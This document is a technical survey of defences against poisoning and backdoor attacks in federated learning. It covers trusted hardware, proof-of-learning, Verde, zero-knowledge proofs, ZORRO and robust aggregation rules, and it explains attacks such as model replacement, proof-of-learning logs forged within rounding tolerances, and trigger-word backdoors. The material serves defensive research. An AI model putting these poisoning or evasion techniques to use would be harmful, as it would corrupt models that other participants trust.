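Using hardware from several manufacturers protects against a flaw in one manufacturer's products. If a client had to train on both an Intel and an AMD machine, Fabricked alone could not fool the aggregator. Using several manufacturers could also help if one of them cheats. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that nothing in the design of attestation prevents a manufacturer from working with a spy agency to issue valid reports for a fake TEE.

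The Ritual developer explains that each additional operator running the same job makes the result more trustworthy, because one honest operator is enough to expose a false result. But each operator that holds the secret data is also another place where it can leak. A hospital could keep both machines in its own building to avoid sharing its records, but then it would have physical access to both, and TEE.fail affects both makes. The aggregator would also need to tolerate the small differences between two honest training runs.

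### Revoking and replacing keys

Once someone discovers that a key has leaked, the manufacturer can revoke its certificate, and verifiers that check the revocation list will reject every later report signed with it. The server in the TEE.fail experiment kept its trusted status, and an attacker who wants to keep poisoning a model won't report the leak. Sakurai notes that the manufacturer may take some time to act even after the leak is discovered. An organisation that uses its own certificates can withdraw its endorsement at once, unless it is the attacker.

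Revoking a key also doesn't repair the model. If the aggregator learns in round 300 that a client's key leaked before round 100, the participants can restore the pre-leak model only if the aggregator has kept its old models and a record of which key signed each update.

On Intel machines, a factory reset replaces the platform's identifier, so endorsements for the old one no longer count. This lets an honest owner recover after an intruder steals the server's key, but a dishonest owner can reset the server, register it again and steal the new key, because the memory encryption hasn't changed.

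A weakness in the signature algorithm itself would affect far more machines at once. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether attestation signatures are affected. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not extend to NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

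A federated learning project could switch its ordinary signatures to a post-quantum algorithm fairly quickly, since each client can install new software and enrol a new key. Attestation keys are harder to replace because the hardware derives them from a secret inside the chip, and verifiers trust them because of the manufacturer's certificates. The project therefore has to wait for the manufacturer to supply new firmware and certificates, and chips that can't support the new algorithm would need replacing. Until then, a post-quantum signature on the update would protect it in transit, but proof of which program produced it would still depend on the older signature in the attestation report.

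## Can a client's work be verified without trusted hardware?

A verifier who doesn't trust the client's hardware can repeat part of the training and compare the results, or ask the client for a mathematical proof. Repeating the training requires the client's data, which federated learning is supposed to keep private, but a zero-knowledge proof keeps the data hidden. As of late 2026, such proofs are practical for simple statements about an update, such as its length, but not for the whole training of a large model. Both methods check only the computation, so a client that relabels a film review and then trains correctly on it would pass.

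### Proof of learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that whoever trains a model should keep a log detailed enough for someone else to repeat the training. They wanted the log to help settle ownership disputes and to let model owners check untrusted workers who train models for them. The log contains the starting weights, a copy of the weights after every $k$ steps (a checkpoint), the examples in each batch, signatures of the training data, and settings such as the learning rate.

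The verifier picks a stretch of the log, loads the checkpoint $W_t$ and repeats the next $k$ steps, which gives it its own result $W'_{t+k}$. It accepts the stretch if

$$d(W_{t+k},\, W'_{t+k}) < \delta ,$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights and $\delta$ is a tolerance. Checking every stretch would cost about as much as the original training. Jia and colleagues therefore suggested checking only the few largest updates in each pass over the data, because they expected a forged log to contain unusually large jumps.

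### Rounding errors and how attackers use them

The verifier needs a tolerance because computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. GPUs divide a long sum among many parallel threads, so the order varies between types of GPU and sometimes between two runs on the same one. Real errors are far smaller, but two honest training runs can still end with different weights.

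*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) shows how an attacker can hide a forgery within the tolerance using almost no computation. The attacker chooses the final weights, fills the log with evenly spaced checkpoints on a straight line towards them, and lists a learning rate close to zero.

In the earlier example of model replacement, the attacker sent an update of +29.1, implying that its copy of the weight went from 2.0 to 31.1. It could support this with a log of 3,000 stretches, each ending 0.0097 higher than it began. When the verifier repeats a stretch with the listed learning rate, the weight hardly moves, so the two results differ by about 0.0097. This is within a tolerance of 0.01, so the whole log passes even though the attacker did no training.

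Fang and colleagues tested the attack on two image classifiers, and it worked even when the verifier checked every update. They also defeated the rule of checking only the largest updates. When the verifier checked five updates per pass, the forger computed five large updates correctly and made up the rest, so the verifier picked the five correct ones every time.

A tolerance that shrinks with the update works better. If $g$ is the logged update and $g'$ is the verifier's, the verifier can require

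$$\lVert g - g' \rVert < \alpha \,\min\{\lVert g\rVert, \lVert g'\rVert\} .$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this stopped every attack known at the time. Fang and colleagues could not prove that it would stop future attacks. They call the best choice of tolerance an open problem, because the size of the rounding errors depends on the hardware and software used for training.

Federated learning makes the easy forgery harder, because the aggregator sets the learning rate and the number of steps. But a client could train normally and shift each checkpoint by slightly less than the tolerance. The verifier starts each stretch of training from the client's own checkpoint, so the shifts can add up. Over 50 stretches with a tolerance of 0.01, the attacker could move a weight by almost 0.5 if the training steps don't push it back. A tight tolerance would therefore act much like a cap on the size of the attacker's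 changes.

### Two workers and a referee

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, avoid the tolerance by making honest results identical. A customer gives the same training job to two or more workers and accepts the result if they all agree. If they disagree, a referee looks for the first point at which their work differs. For a job of 1,000 steps, the dispute might run as follows:

1. Each worker sends the hashes of 20 checkpoints, one for every 50 steps. The hashes match up to step 350 and differ at step 400.
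2. Both workers repeat steps 351 to 400 and hash the result of each one. The hashes first differ after step 367.
3. For step 367, each worker sends hashes that cover the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation on which the workers disagree.
4. If they disagree about which operation comes next or what its inputs are, the referee can settle the matter from the program and the earlier hashes. If only the outputs differ, the referee carries out that one operation itself.

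The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources that running the model would take. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the workers repeat less than 6 percent of the training.

If at least one worker is honest, the referee always accepts the correct result. If all of them cheat in different ways, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the remaining worker's wrong result. The customer therefore needs workers who are unlikely to collude.

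Arun and colleagues wrote a library that fixes the order of additions so that different GPUs produce identical results. With the library, training a Llama language model with about a billion parameters was 67 percent slower on an A100 GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory. On the smaller T4, training took almost five times as long. The library supports only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per worker, which rules out the largest models. An earlier method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh slows training less, but it records how the first worker rounded its numbers. Arun and colleagues estimate that these records take up 18 megabytes per training step for a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters.

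Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, accept rounding differences and set a separate tolerance for each operation. They measured how much results vary across four types of GPU and found that, for language models and similar networks, the tolerances could be 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical worst case. No attack succeeded against the measured tolerances, whereas up to 2.4 percent of attacks on Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, succeeded against the theoretical limits alone. The tighter check requires a committee with an honest majority to vote on the disputed operation.

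*TAO*'s experiments cover only inference (running a finished model on an input). Verde can also settle disputes about training. In training, an error that the verifier tolerates in one step becomes part of the starting point for the next, so *TAO*'s results don't show that its tolerances would be safe for training.

### Recomputation needs the data

Verde's referee has access to the training data, and a verifier of a proof of learning needs at least the batches used in the steps it repeats. That suits a customer who owns the data and pays others for computing power. In federated learning, the client owns the data and is also the party under suspicion. A hospital, for example, can't send its patient records to a competitor to have its update checked.

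The hospital could hire two cloud providers to train on its records and use Verde to find out if one of them cheated. This would protect the hospital from a dishonest provider, but both providers would see the records. The other hospitals would still have no protection against reversed labels.

Recomputation is more useful when the data are public or the client will disclose a sample. An aggregator that trains on a disclosed sample can also look at the labels, which no proof about the computation would allow.

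### Proving that a hidden update is short

In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that it knows secret data that satisfy a published statement. The prover can always succeed if the statement is true, but has only a negligible chance if it is false. The verifier learns nothing else about the secret, so the protection depends entirely on what the statement says.

These proofs are particularly useful under secure aggregation, because they let the aggregator enforce a norm bound on updates that it never sees.

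The statement for client $k$ can be written as

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{norm}} = \Big\{ (C_k, B;\ \Delta_k, r_k) :\ C_k = \mathrm{Com}(\Delta_k; r_k)\ \wedge\ \sum_j \Delta_{k,j}^2 \le B^2 \Big\} .$$

The values before the semicolon, a commitment $C_k$ to the update and the maximum allowed length $B$, are public. The update $\Delta_k$ and the random number $r_k$ that hides it in the commitment are secret. The client proves that it knows an update matching the commitment whose length is at most $B$.

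Suppose a model has two weights, the client's update is (0.3, 0.4), and the bound is 0.6. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the client multiplies everything by ten, which gives an update of (3, 4) and a bound of 6. One common type of proof then works roughly like this:

1. The client commits to 3 and 4, and to the amount by which the squares stay below the limit: $s = 36 - 9 - 16 = 11$.
2. To show that $s$ is not negative, the client writes it as six binary digits, 001011, and commits to each digit. Every digit $b$ has to satisfy $b(b-1) = 0$, which is true only of 0 and 1, and together the digits have to give $s$.
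3. The verifier sends a random number $z$. The client combines all these equations into a single one, multiplying the first by $z$, the second by $z^2$ and so on. If even one equation is false, the combined equation holds for only a few of the enormous number of possible values of $z$.
4. The client sends an answer that lets the verifier check the combined equation against the commitments. Extra random numbers in the answer hide the secret values.

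If an attacker's first number is 291 (for +29.1), then $s = 36 - 84{,}681 - 16 = -84{,}661$, which six binary digits can't represent. The arithmetic is modulo a very large prime, so this negative number becomes a huge positive one, but that doesn't fit in six binary digits either. The client must also prove that each entry of the update is within a limited range. Otherwise, an attacker could choose entries so large that their squares wrap around the prime and appear to have a small sum.

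The aggregator must also make sure the update in the proof is the one that enters the secure sum. Otherwise, an attacker could prove that the update (3, 4) is short and then contribute (291, 4).

### EIFFeL and VFEFL

Roy Chowdhury's *EIFFeL* accepts any validity rule that can be expressed as a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications, such as a norm bound. It needs only one aggregator, whereas VeilFL's length check relies on two. Each client splits its update and its proof into secret shares and distributes them to the other clients, who act as verifiers. The shares contain redundant information, so the aggregator can reach the right verdict even if some of the verifying clients lie. The aggregator then learns only the sum of the valid updates.

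In a test with 100 clients and 10 percent poisoning, EIFFeL trained a model on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to the same accuracy as without an attack. RoFL also uses zero-knowledge proofs to keep malformed updates out of the average.

A norm-bound proof doesn't stop the relabelled film review, whose update of −0.05 is as short as the honest +0.05.

In *VFEFL*, Cai, Han and Meng (2025) use proofs to support a more discriminating rule. Clients encrypt their models and prove relationships between the encrypted values, and the aggregator uses its own clean dataset to help recognise malicious models. They designed a new aggregation rule because they considered existing ones either too easy to evade or too complex for fast proofs. The system needs no second aggregator, but it assumes that the aggregator follows the protocol and that at least two clients are honest.

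### ZORRO: proving that a client ran a defence

*ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025) has each client search its own model for backdoors and prove that it did so. The method is for split learning, a relative of federated learning for clients with little computing power. Each client holds only the first and last layers of the network, while a server runs the layers in between. The clients train one after another, and each passes its layers to the next.

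A client receives three earlier versions of these layers and trains a fourth. It then gives each version a risk score, removes the one with the highest score and marks the one with the lowest as the next client's starting point. The newest version's score is reduced by 30 percent so that training moves forward when nobody is cheating.

To compute the score, the client arranges an update's numbers in a square and applies the discrete cosine transform, which separates gradual variations from rapid ones. It then adds up the sizes of the gradual ones. A backdoor contradicts what the model has already learned, and Sheybani and colleagues expect this conflict to increase the score.

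The proof shows that the client used the versions whose hashes the server has on record, calculated the scores correctly and picked the right versions to remove and recommend. Proving the transform directly would be slow, so the verifier uses a random check instead. To test whether a matrix $C$ equals the product $AB$, it picks a random vector $r$ and compares

$$Cr \quad \text{with} \quad A(Br) .$$

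Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes far less work than multiplying two matrices, and if $C$ is wrong, repeated checks are very likely to reveal it. This made the proof about 100 times faster.

In the standard test, two of ten clients were malicious, and 75 percent of their training data was poisoned. On CIFAR-10, ZORRO reduced the attack success rate from 93.3 to 4.5 percent, close to the 3.7 percent measured without an attack. The model's accuracy was 73.0 percent, compared with 74.6 percent without an attack.

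The researchers' abstract puts the attack success rate under ZORRO below 6 percent, but on MNIST it averaged 37 percent. They explain that ZORRO removed the poisoned models in all three runs, and that in one run a clean model probably happened to respond to the trigger with the attacker's chosen label. On the other five datasets, the rate stayed below 5 percent. They also tried several adaptive attacks, including one that shaped the backdoor to avoid the frequencies that would reveal it. The most successful attack disguised the backdoor with random noise and reached 6.2 percent.

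A valid proof shows that the client ran the check, not that it trained honestly. An attacker who finds a poisoned model with a low score can follow the protocol exactly and produce a valid proof. ZORRO also needs at least one clean model to start from.

In the CIFAR-10 test, a client held only 14,666 of the model's 11.2 million parameters. A client in ordinary federated learning trains the whole model, so the same check would have to cover about 760 times as many parameters.

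### Would flipped labels fail zkFed's proof?

In *Secure UAV-assisted Federated Learning*, Al Zami, Uddin and Nguyen (2025) present zkFed, a system in which a drone aggregates updates from devices on the ground. They report that poisoned updates fail its zero-knowledge verification, but their published algorithm does not support this claim.

Each client trains a model, encrypts its weights $w_i$ with a random number $s_i$ and signs the result. The encryption has the form

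$$\mathrm{Enc}(w_i) = g^{w_i} h^{s_i}, \qquad \prod_i \mathrm{Enc}(w_i) = g^{\sum_i w_i}\, h^{\sum_i s_i},$$

so anyone can multiply the encrypted weights to get an encryption of their sum. The aggregator does this and proves that it multiplied correctly. The clients make no proofs at all, so there is no proof that a poisoned update could fail.

Suppose two clients start from a weight of zero. The honest one ends with +0.05, and the one with the flipped label ends with −0.05. The aggregator multiplies the two encrypted values and gets an encryption of zero, which is the correct sum, so its proof is valid. The proof would fail only if the aggregator had made a mistake or cheated. The published algorithm doesn't fully protect against that either, because the clients' encrypted weights are a secret input to the proof, and nothing in the proof ties them to the values the clients signed.

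In the experiment, one client began training on flipped labels in round 20. Final accuracy with zkFed was 92 percent on MNIST and 72 percent on Fashion-MNIST, compared with about 80 and 62 percent without it. Al Zami and colleagues attribute the difference to the proof rejecting the malicious client. The proof they describe can't do this, so the simulation either excluded the client in some other way or assumed the rejection. They also calculated their attack success rates from the model's accuracy and describe the resulting behaviour as idealised. The results are therefore not evidence that zero-knowledge proofs detect flipped labels.

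### Proving the training itself

*ZKBoost* (2026) sets out what a proof of training should establish: the prover knows a dataset that matches a commitment, and running the agreed algorithm on it produces the committed model. *ZKBoost* applies this to XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. For a client in federated learning, the statement would be

$$C_D = \mathrm{Com}(D_k; r)\ \wedge\ C_\Delta = \mathrm{Com}(\Delta_k; r')\ \wedge\ \Delta_k = \mathrm{Train}(w_t, D_k) - w_t ,$$

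where the dataset $D_k$, the update $\Delta_k$ and the random numbers $r$ and $r'$ remain secret. The training settings have to be part of the statement, including the order of the batches. Otherwise, a client could try many orders and keep the one that does the most damage.

Such a proof would give the aggregator what remote attestation is supposed to give it, without requiring trust in a chip manufacturer.

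It would also let auditors investigate without seeing the dataset. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which a model's owner first proves that the committed model was trained on the committed data. Auditors can later request any calculation on that data, with a proof that the result is correct. If a backdoor responded to the word "Firstly", for instance, an auditor could ask each client how many of its examples paired that word with the attacker's answer. The client would have to answer truthfully but wouldn't have to reveal any other text.

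The obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs require. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen, a system from 2024, takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of the image classifier VGG-11. At that rate, a client that makes five passes over 500 pictures in batches of 50 would need about 12.5 hours to prove the 50 steps in one round. Arun and colleagues estimate that proving a computation takes at least 10,000 times as much work as running it. Liang and colleagues also report that proofs of training with differential privacy can take around 100 hours on CIFAR-10, and they consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model with current techniques.

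### Proving the result instead

Liang and colleagues prove how well the finished model performs, not how it was trained. The trainer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses some test text, because a trainer who knew the text in advance could prepare a model that did well on it and badly elsewhere. The trainer then proves the committed model's error on that text without revealing the weights.

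An aggregator could use the same method to reject hidden updates that make the model much worse. It would be less useful against a backdoor, because the auditor doesn't know the trigger. It might also count against an honest client whose data differ from the test text.

*ZK-HybridFL* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026) lets each client choose the test data from its own private dataset. The client commits to its model and a test batch, and proves the model's error on that batch. Other participants then favour models with low errors. The main proof covers inference, not training, although Taherpour and Wang write that only correctly trained updates can influence their shared ledger. A client that has flipped all its labels would test its model on flipped labels too, and could truthfully prove a low error. The system also includes checks against updates that barely change the model, and a way to challenge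 suspicious contributions.

### What is practical in late 2026

The reported costs depend much more on the statement than on the size of the model:

| System | What the proof establishes | Model size | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | A hidden update obeys a rule | Classifier for MNIST | 2.4 seconds per round for each client |
| zkFed | The aggregator added encrypted weights correctly | 230,000 parameters | 1.5 milliseconds for the aggregator |
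| ZORRO | The client ran the backdoor check | 1 million parameters on the client | Under 10 seconds |
| Kaizen | One training step is correct | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | A committed model's error on chosen text | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The same | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

On these figures, a group of institutions could already require norm-bound proofs for small models in every round, and a check like ZORRO's for models of up to about a million parameters. Proofs of full training are realistic only for much simpler models or very short runs. Zero-knowledge proofs of a language model's performance seem close to practical, although the *zkLLMPoT* times cover only the model's main operations, so a complete proof may take longer.

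Even the less demanding proofs would be difficult to compute on a phone. Sheybani and colleagues measured their proving times on a server with up to 100 parallel threads. ZORRO needed up to 943 megabytes of memory, and its communication stayed below 200 megabytes for models with up to ten million parameters on the client. Each EIFFeL client sent 9.5 megabytes. zkFed's proof and signature together added only 7.8 kilobytes, but its short proving time suggests that the proof covers very little computation.

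Rounding is a problem here too, because proof systems calculate with whole numbers, while GPUs normally train with rounded decimals. Liang and colleagues prove their statement about a copy of the model with weights converted to whole numbers. A client that trained in the usual way would have to repeat its training in the proof system's arithmetic or prove that its result lies within a tolerance. An attacker could again exploit that tolerance.

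The choice of proof system also determines whom the participants have to trust. *ZK-HybridFL* and zkFed use Groth16, which produces short proofs that anyone can check but needs a one-time setup. Whoever keeps the secret numbers from that setup can forge proofs, so the aggregator shouldn't run it alone. ZORRO needs no trusted setup, and its proofs are designed to withstand quantum computers. But each proof convinces only the verifier who took part in the exchange, so each client has to convince both the server and the next client, and an auditor can't check the proof later.

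## How does robust aggregation limit a bad update?

A client that relabels its data and then trains correctly can pass every check described so far, so its update reaches the aggregator. The aggregator can still limit the damage by how it combines updates, but giving some clients less weight in the average is not enough.

### Why no weighted average is safe

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for every linear rule. Let $n$ now stand for the number of clients, and suppose the aggregator computes

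$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \Delta_i ,$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ may differ but none is zero. If client $n$ wants the result to be $U$, it sends

$$\Delta_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i \Delta_i\Big).$$

The honest updates cancel out, leaving only $U$. Model replacement uses the same formula, with weights that depend on the number of training examples. If the attacker's weight is halved, the attacker can compensate by sending an update about twice as large. A weight of zero would stop the attack, but the aggregator would need to know which client to exclude.

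A simple nonlinear rule picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this rule tolerates one attacker but not two. Suppose three honest clients send 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. One attacker sends 100, and the other sends 25.15, which is the average of all five updates. The average always has the smallest total squared distance, so the rule picks 25.15.

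### The main rules

The aggregation rules researchers use today ignore or shrink updates that are far from the rest. If five clients send single-number updates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5, the average is 0.46, which is higher than four of the five.

Norm clipping enforces a norm bound $M$:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\Delta_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert\Delta_i\rVert / M)} .$$

With $M = 0.5$, the 1.5 becomes 0.5 and the average falls to 0.26. Choosing $M$ requires knowing how long honest updates usually are, but not how many attackers there are. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits. In most rounds, 90 percent of honest updates were shorter than 2. A bound of 3 suppressed the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy, but a bound of 5 was too loose to suppress it.

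The coordinate-wise median handles each weight of the model separately. It sorts the clients' values for that weight and takes the middle one, here 0.2. The trimmed mean also sorts them, but it drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest:

$$F_j = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n} \sum_{x \in U_j} x ,$$

where $U_j$ contains the values for weight $j$ that remain after removing a share $\beta$ at each end. If the aggregator drops one value at each end, the result is $(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3)/3 \approx 0.23$. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that $\beta$ must be at least as large as the share of attackers, whereas the median needs no such estimate. Both rules also help against data poisoning: when 2 of 40 clients trained on wrong digit labels, either one recovered most of the accuracy that plain averaging lost.

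Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates. (They named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire, because researchers call a client that may send anything "Byzantine".) If there are at most $f$ attackers, each update gets the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ contains its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours. The aggregator uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. With $f = 1$, each of the five updates has two neighbours. The two updates of 0.2 score 0.01, those of 0.1 and 0.3 score 0.02, and 1.5 scores 3.13, so Krum returns 0.2. An attacker can no longer drag the choice towards itself with a distant update, because that update is nobody's near neighbour. Krum's guarantee requires $n > 2f + 2$, so two attackers call for at least seven clients.

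Krum wastes the work of every client but one. MultiKrum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores instead, and practitioners usually prefer it.

FLTrust takes a different approach. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the aggregator collect a small clean dataset of its own, perhaps 100 examples, and train on it in every round. This gives a trusted update $\Delta_0$. Each client's update receives a trust score according to how well its direction matches:

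$$T_i = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0)\big), \qquad F = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j} \sum_i T_i\, \frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\, \Delta_i .$$

Suppose a model has two weights and the trusted update is (0.3, 0.4). A client that sends (6, 8) gets a trust score of 1 because its update points in the same direction, but the aggregator shrinks the update to (0.3, 0.4). A client that sends (4, 3) scores 0.96. The aggregator ignores updates that score zero, such as (−3, −4), which points the opposite way, and (−4, 3), which is at a right angle to the trusted update. An honest client with kangaroo pictures could get a low score if the clean dataset contains no kangaroos.

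The table compares the rules on the five updates. The number of weights in the model is $d$.

| Rule | Result | What the aggregator must know | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.46 | Nothing | $nd$ |
| Norm clipping, $M = 0.5$ | 0.26 | Usual length of honest updates | $nd$ |
| Median | 0.20 | Nothing | About $nd$ |
| Trimmed mean | 0.23 | Maximum share of attackers | About $nd$ |
| Krum | 0.20 | Maximum number of attackers | About $n^2 d$ |
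| MultiKrum, $m = 4$ | 0.20 | Maximum number of attackers | About $n^2 d$ |
| FLTrust, trusted update 0.2 | 0.20 | A small clean dataset | $nd$, plus its own training |

For 100 clients and a billion weights, Krum needs on the order of ten trillion operations per round, about a hundred times as many as the median does.

### When the outlier is honest

The median of the five updates is 0.2 whether the 1.5 comes from an attacker or from an honest hospital with rare cases, and the five numbers alone don't show which. If an attacker sent it, 0.2 equals the average of the four honest updates. If the hospital sent it, the right answer is 0.46, the average of all five, so the median moves the model less than half as far as it should.

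An aggregation rule that ignores honest outliers can damage a model even when there is no attacker. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give the example of an odd number of clients that alternately hold +1 and −1. The true average is close to zero, but the median and Krum both return +1 or −1. They also trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients on non-IID data in which some digits were much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached an accuracy of 98.8 percent, Krum 89.9 and the median 80.4. These drops in accuracy were about what one would expect from a model that had learned only the two or three most common digits.

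A method called centred clipping lost nothing in the same test. It starts from a guess $v$ at the average and limits how far each client can pull away from it:

$$F = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\Delta_i - v)\,\min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_i - v\rVert}\Big).$$

Every client keeps some influence, so a rare case still counts for something. An attacker keeps some influence too.

### Mixing and clipping beforehand

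Another remedy is to make the honest updates more alike before applying one of the rules. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for testing robust aggregation, includes four such steps: bucketing, nearest-neighbour mixing, clipping at a fixed length and adaptive clipping.

Bucketing, from Karimireddy and colleagues, randomly divides the updates into small groups and averages each group. With groups of two, the five updates might become 0.2 (from 0.1 and 0.3), 0.85 (from 0.2 and 1.5) and 0.2 (the one left over). Averaging $s$ updates divides the variance between honest groups by about $s$, but it can also multiply the share of bad inputs by $s$. In this example, the bad share rises from one in five updates to one in three groups. The aggregator must keep $s$ small enough that the share of bad groups stays below the limit of the aggregation rule applied next,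 which is a quarter for Krum and half for the median.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) object in *Fixing by Mixing* that the random grouping gives good results only on average and weakens the worst-case guarantee. They propose nearest-neighbour mixing, which uses no randomness and replaces each update with the average of its $n - f$ nearest updates, including itself. With $f = 1$, the four small updates all become 0.2, and the 1.5 becomes $(1.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2)/4 = 0.55$. The aggregator then applies the median or another rule to the mixed values. Mixing requires the distance between every pair of updates, so it takes about as much computation as Krum.

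Clipping at a fixed length has a theoretical flaw. Suppose all the honest updates are identical and have length 10, but the bound is 1. The right answer is obvious, yet the clipped result is only a tenth as long. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, proved that any fixed bound destroys the formal robustness guarantee of the rule that follows it. They propose adaptive robust clipping (ARC), which sets the bound anew in each round:

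1. Sort the updates by length.
2. Calculate $k = \lfloor 2(f/n)(n-f) \rfloor$.
3. Shrink the $k$ longest updates to the length of the next longest.

For the five updates and $f = 1$, $k$ is 1, and the 1.5 shrinks to 0.3. With 100 clients and up to ten attackers, the aggregator would shrink the 18 longest updates. Since $k$ is never smaller than $f$, at least one honest update reaches or exceeds the bound, so no attacker's update can end up longer than every honest one. Sorting the updates adds little computation to the main rule.

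### What the theorems guarantee

In this literature, "robust" means that the result stays close to the average of the honest updates. *Fixing by Mixing* calls a rule $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for every group $S$ of $n - f$ clients,

$$\lVert F - \bar\Delta_S \rVert^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S} \lVert \Delta_i - \bar\Delta_S \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\bar\Delta_S$ is the group's average. The condition has to hold for every group because any of them might be the honest one. On the right is $\kappa$ times the variance within the group. If the honest clients all agree, the rule must return exactly what they sent. The more they differ, the larger the error it may make.

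The five updates show why $\kappa$ can't be zero. The honest average is 0.2 if the client that sent 1.5 is malicious, and 0.55 if the client that sent 0.1 is malicious. The aggregator receives the same updates in both cases, so it must give the same output, and that output will be at least 0.175 away from the honest average in one of them. The median is right in the first case and off by 0.35 in the second, where its squared error is about 0.40 times the honest variance.

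In general, no rule can have a $\kappa$ below

$$\frac{f}{n-2f} ,$$

which is 1/3 for five clients and one attacker. As $f$ approaches half of $n$, the limit goes to infinity. When half of the clients are malicious, they can agree on a false value among themselves, and the aggregator can't tell which half is honest.

The trimmed mean comes close to this limit. With 100 clients and ten attackers, the limit is 0.125 and the trimmed mean's coefficient, leaving out a constant factor, is about 0.14. Krum and the median do worse when there are few attackers, because their coefficients don't fall towards zero as $f$ does. This is consistent with their failure in the experiment without attackers. Nearest-neighbour mixing corrects this, bringing the median's $\kappa$ down to at most 0.16 for one attacker among 100 clients.

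In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust in this sense. They assign each rule a single number, $\kappa^\star$, the smallest $\kappa$ for which the inequality always holds. For 100 clients and ten attackers, their formulas put $\kappa^\star$ between 1.20 and 6.56 for Krum, and between 0.50 and 2.62 for MultiKrum with $m = 90$. The ranges overlap, so they don't prove that MultiKrum is better here, but they are consistent with practitioners' preference for it.

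### The error that remains

A bound on one round leads to a bound on the whole training run. *Fixing by Mixing* measures the final error by the squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss, which would be zero at the bottom of a valley in that loss. After $T$ rounds, it is at most

$$4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\mathcal L_0 - \mathcal L^*)}{T} ,$$

where $G^2$ is a limit on the variance between honest clients' gradients, $L$ measures how quickly gradients can change, and $\mathcal L_0 - \mathcal L^*$ is how far the loss can fall from its starting value. The second term shrinks as training continues, but the first does not. The attackers can keep exploiting the differences between honest clients for as long as training lasts.

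Collecting more data helps only if those differences are due to chance. Yin and colleagues studied clients whose data all come from the same distribution. If each of $n$ clients has $s$ examples and a share $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious, the trimmed mean's error is of the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sn}} ,$$

and no method can do substantially better in $\alpha$, $s$ and $n$. The median adds a term of $1/s$, which matters when clients have little data. The attackers' contribution, $\alpha/\sqrt{s}$, falls as $s$ grows because honest updates become more alike. If one hospital treats children and another treats the elderly, more records from each won't make their updates agree.

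The limit of one half is also too optimistic for non-IID data. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example with two honest clients that train a single weight $\theta$. One client's gradient is $\theta$ and the other's is 0, so the variance between them is $\theta^2/4$, which has no upper limit. They therefore let the variance grow with the average gradient:

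$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H} \lVert \nabla\mathcal L_i - \nabla\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}\rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the set of honest clients. Under this condition, no algorithm can guarantee a useful model once the malicious share reaches

$$\frac{1}{2+B^2} .$$

In the example with two clients, $B = 1$, so the limit is one third. With $B = 2$ it would be one sixth. Like the argument about 0.2 and 0.55, the proof sets up two situations that look the same to the aggregator but have different honest clients, and shows that every possible model does badly in at least one of them.

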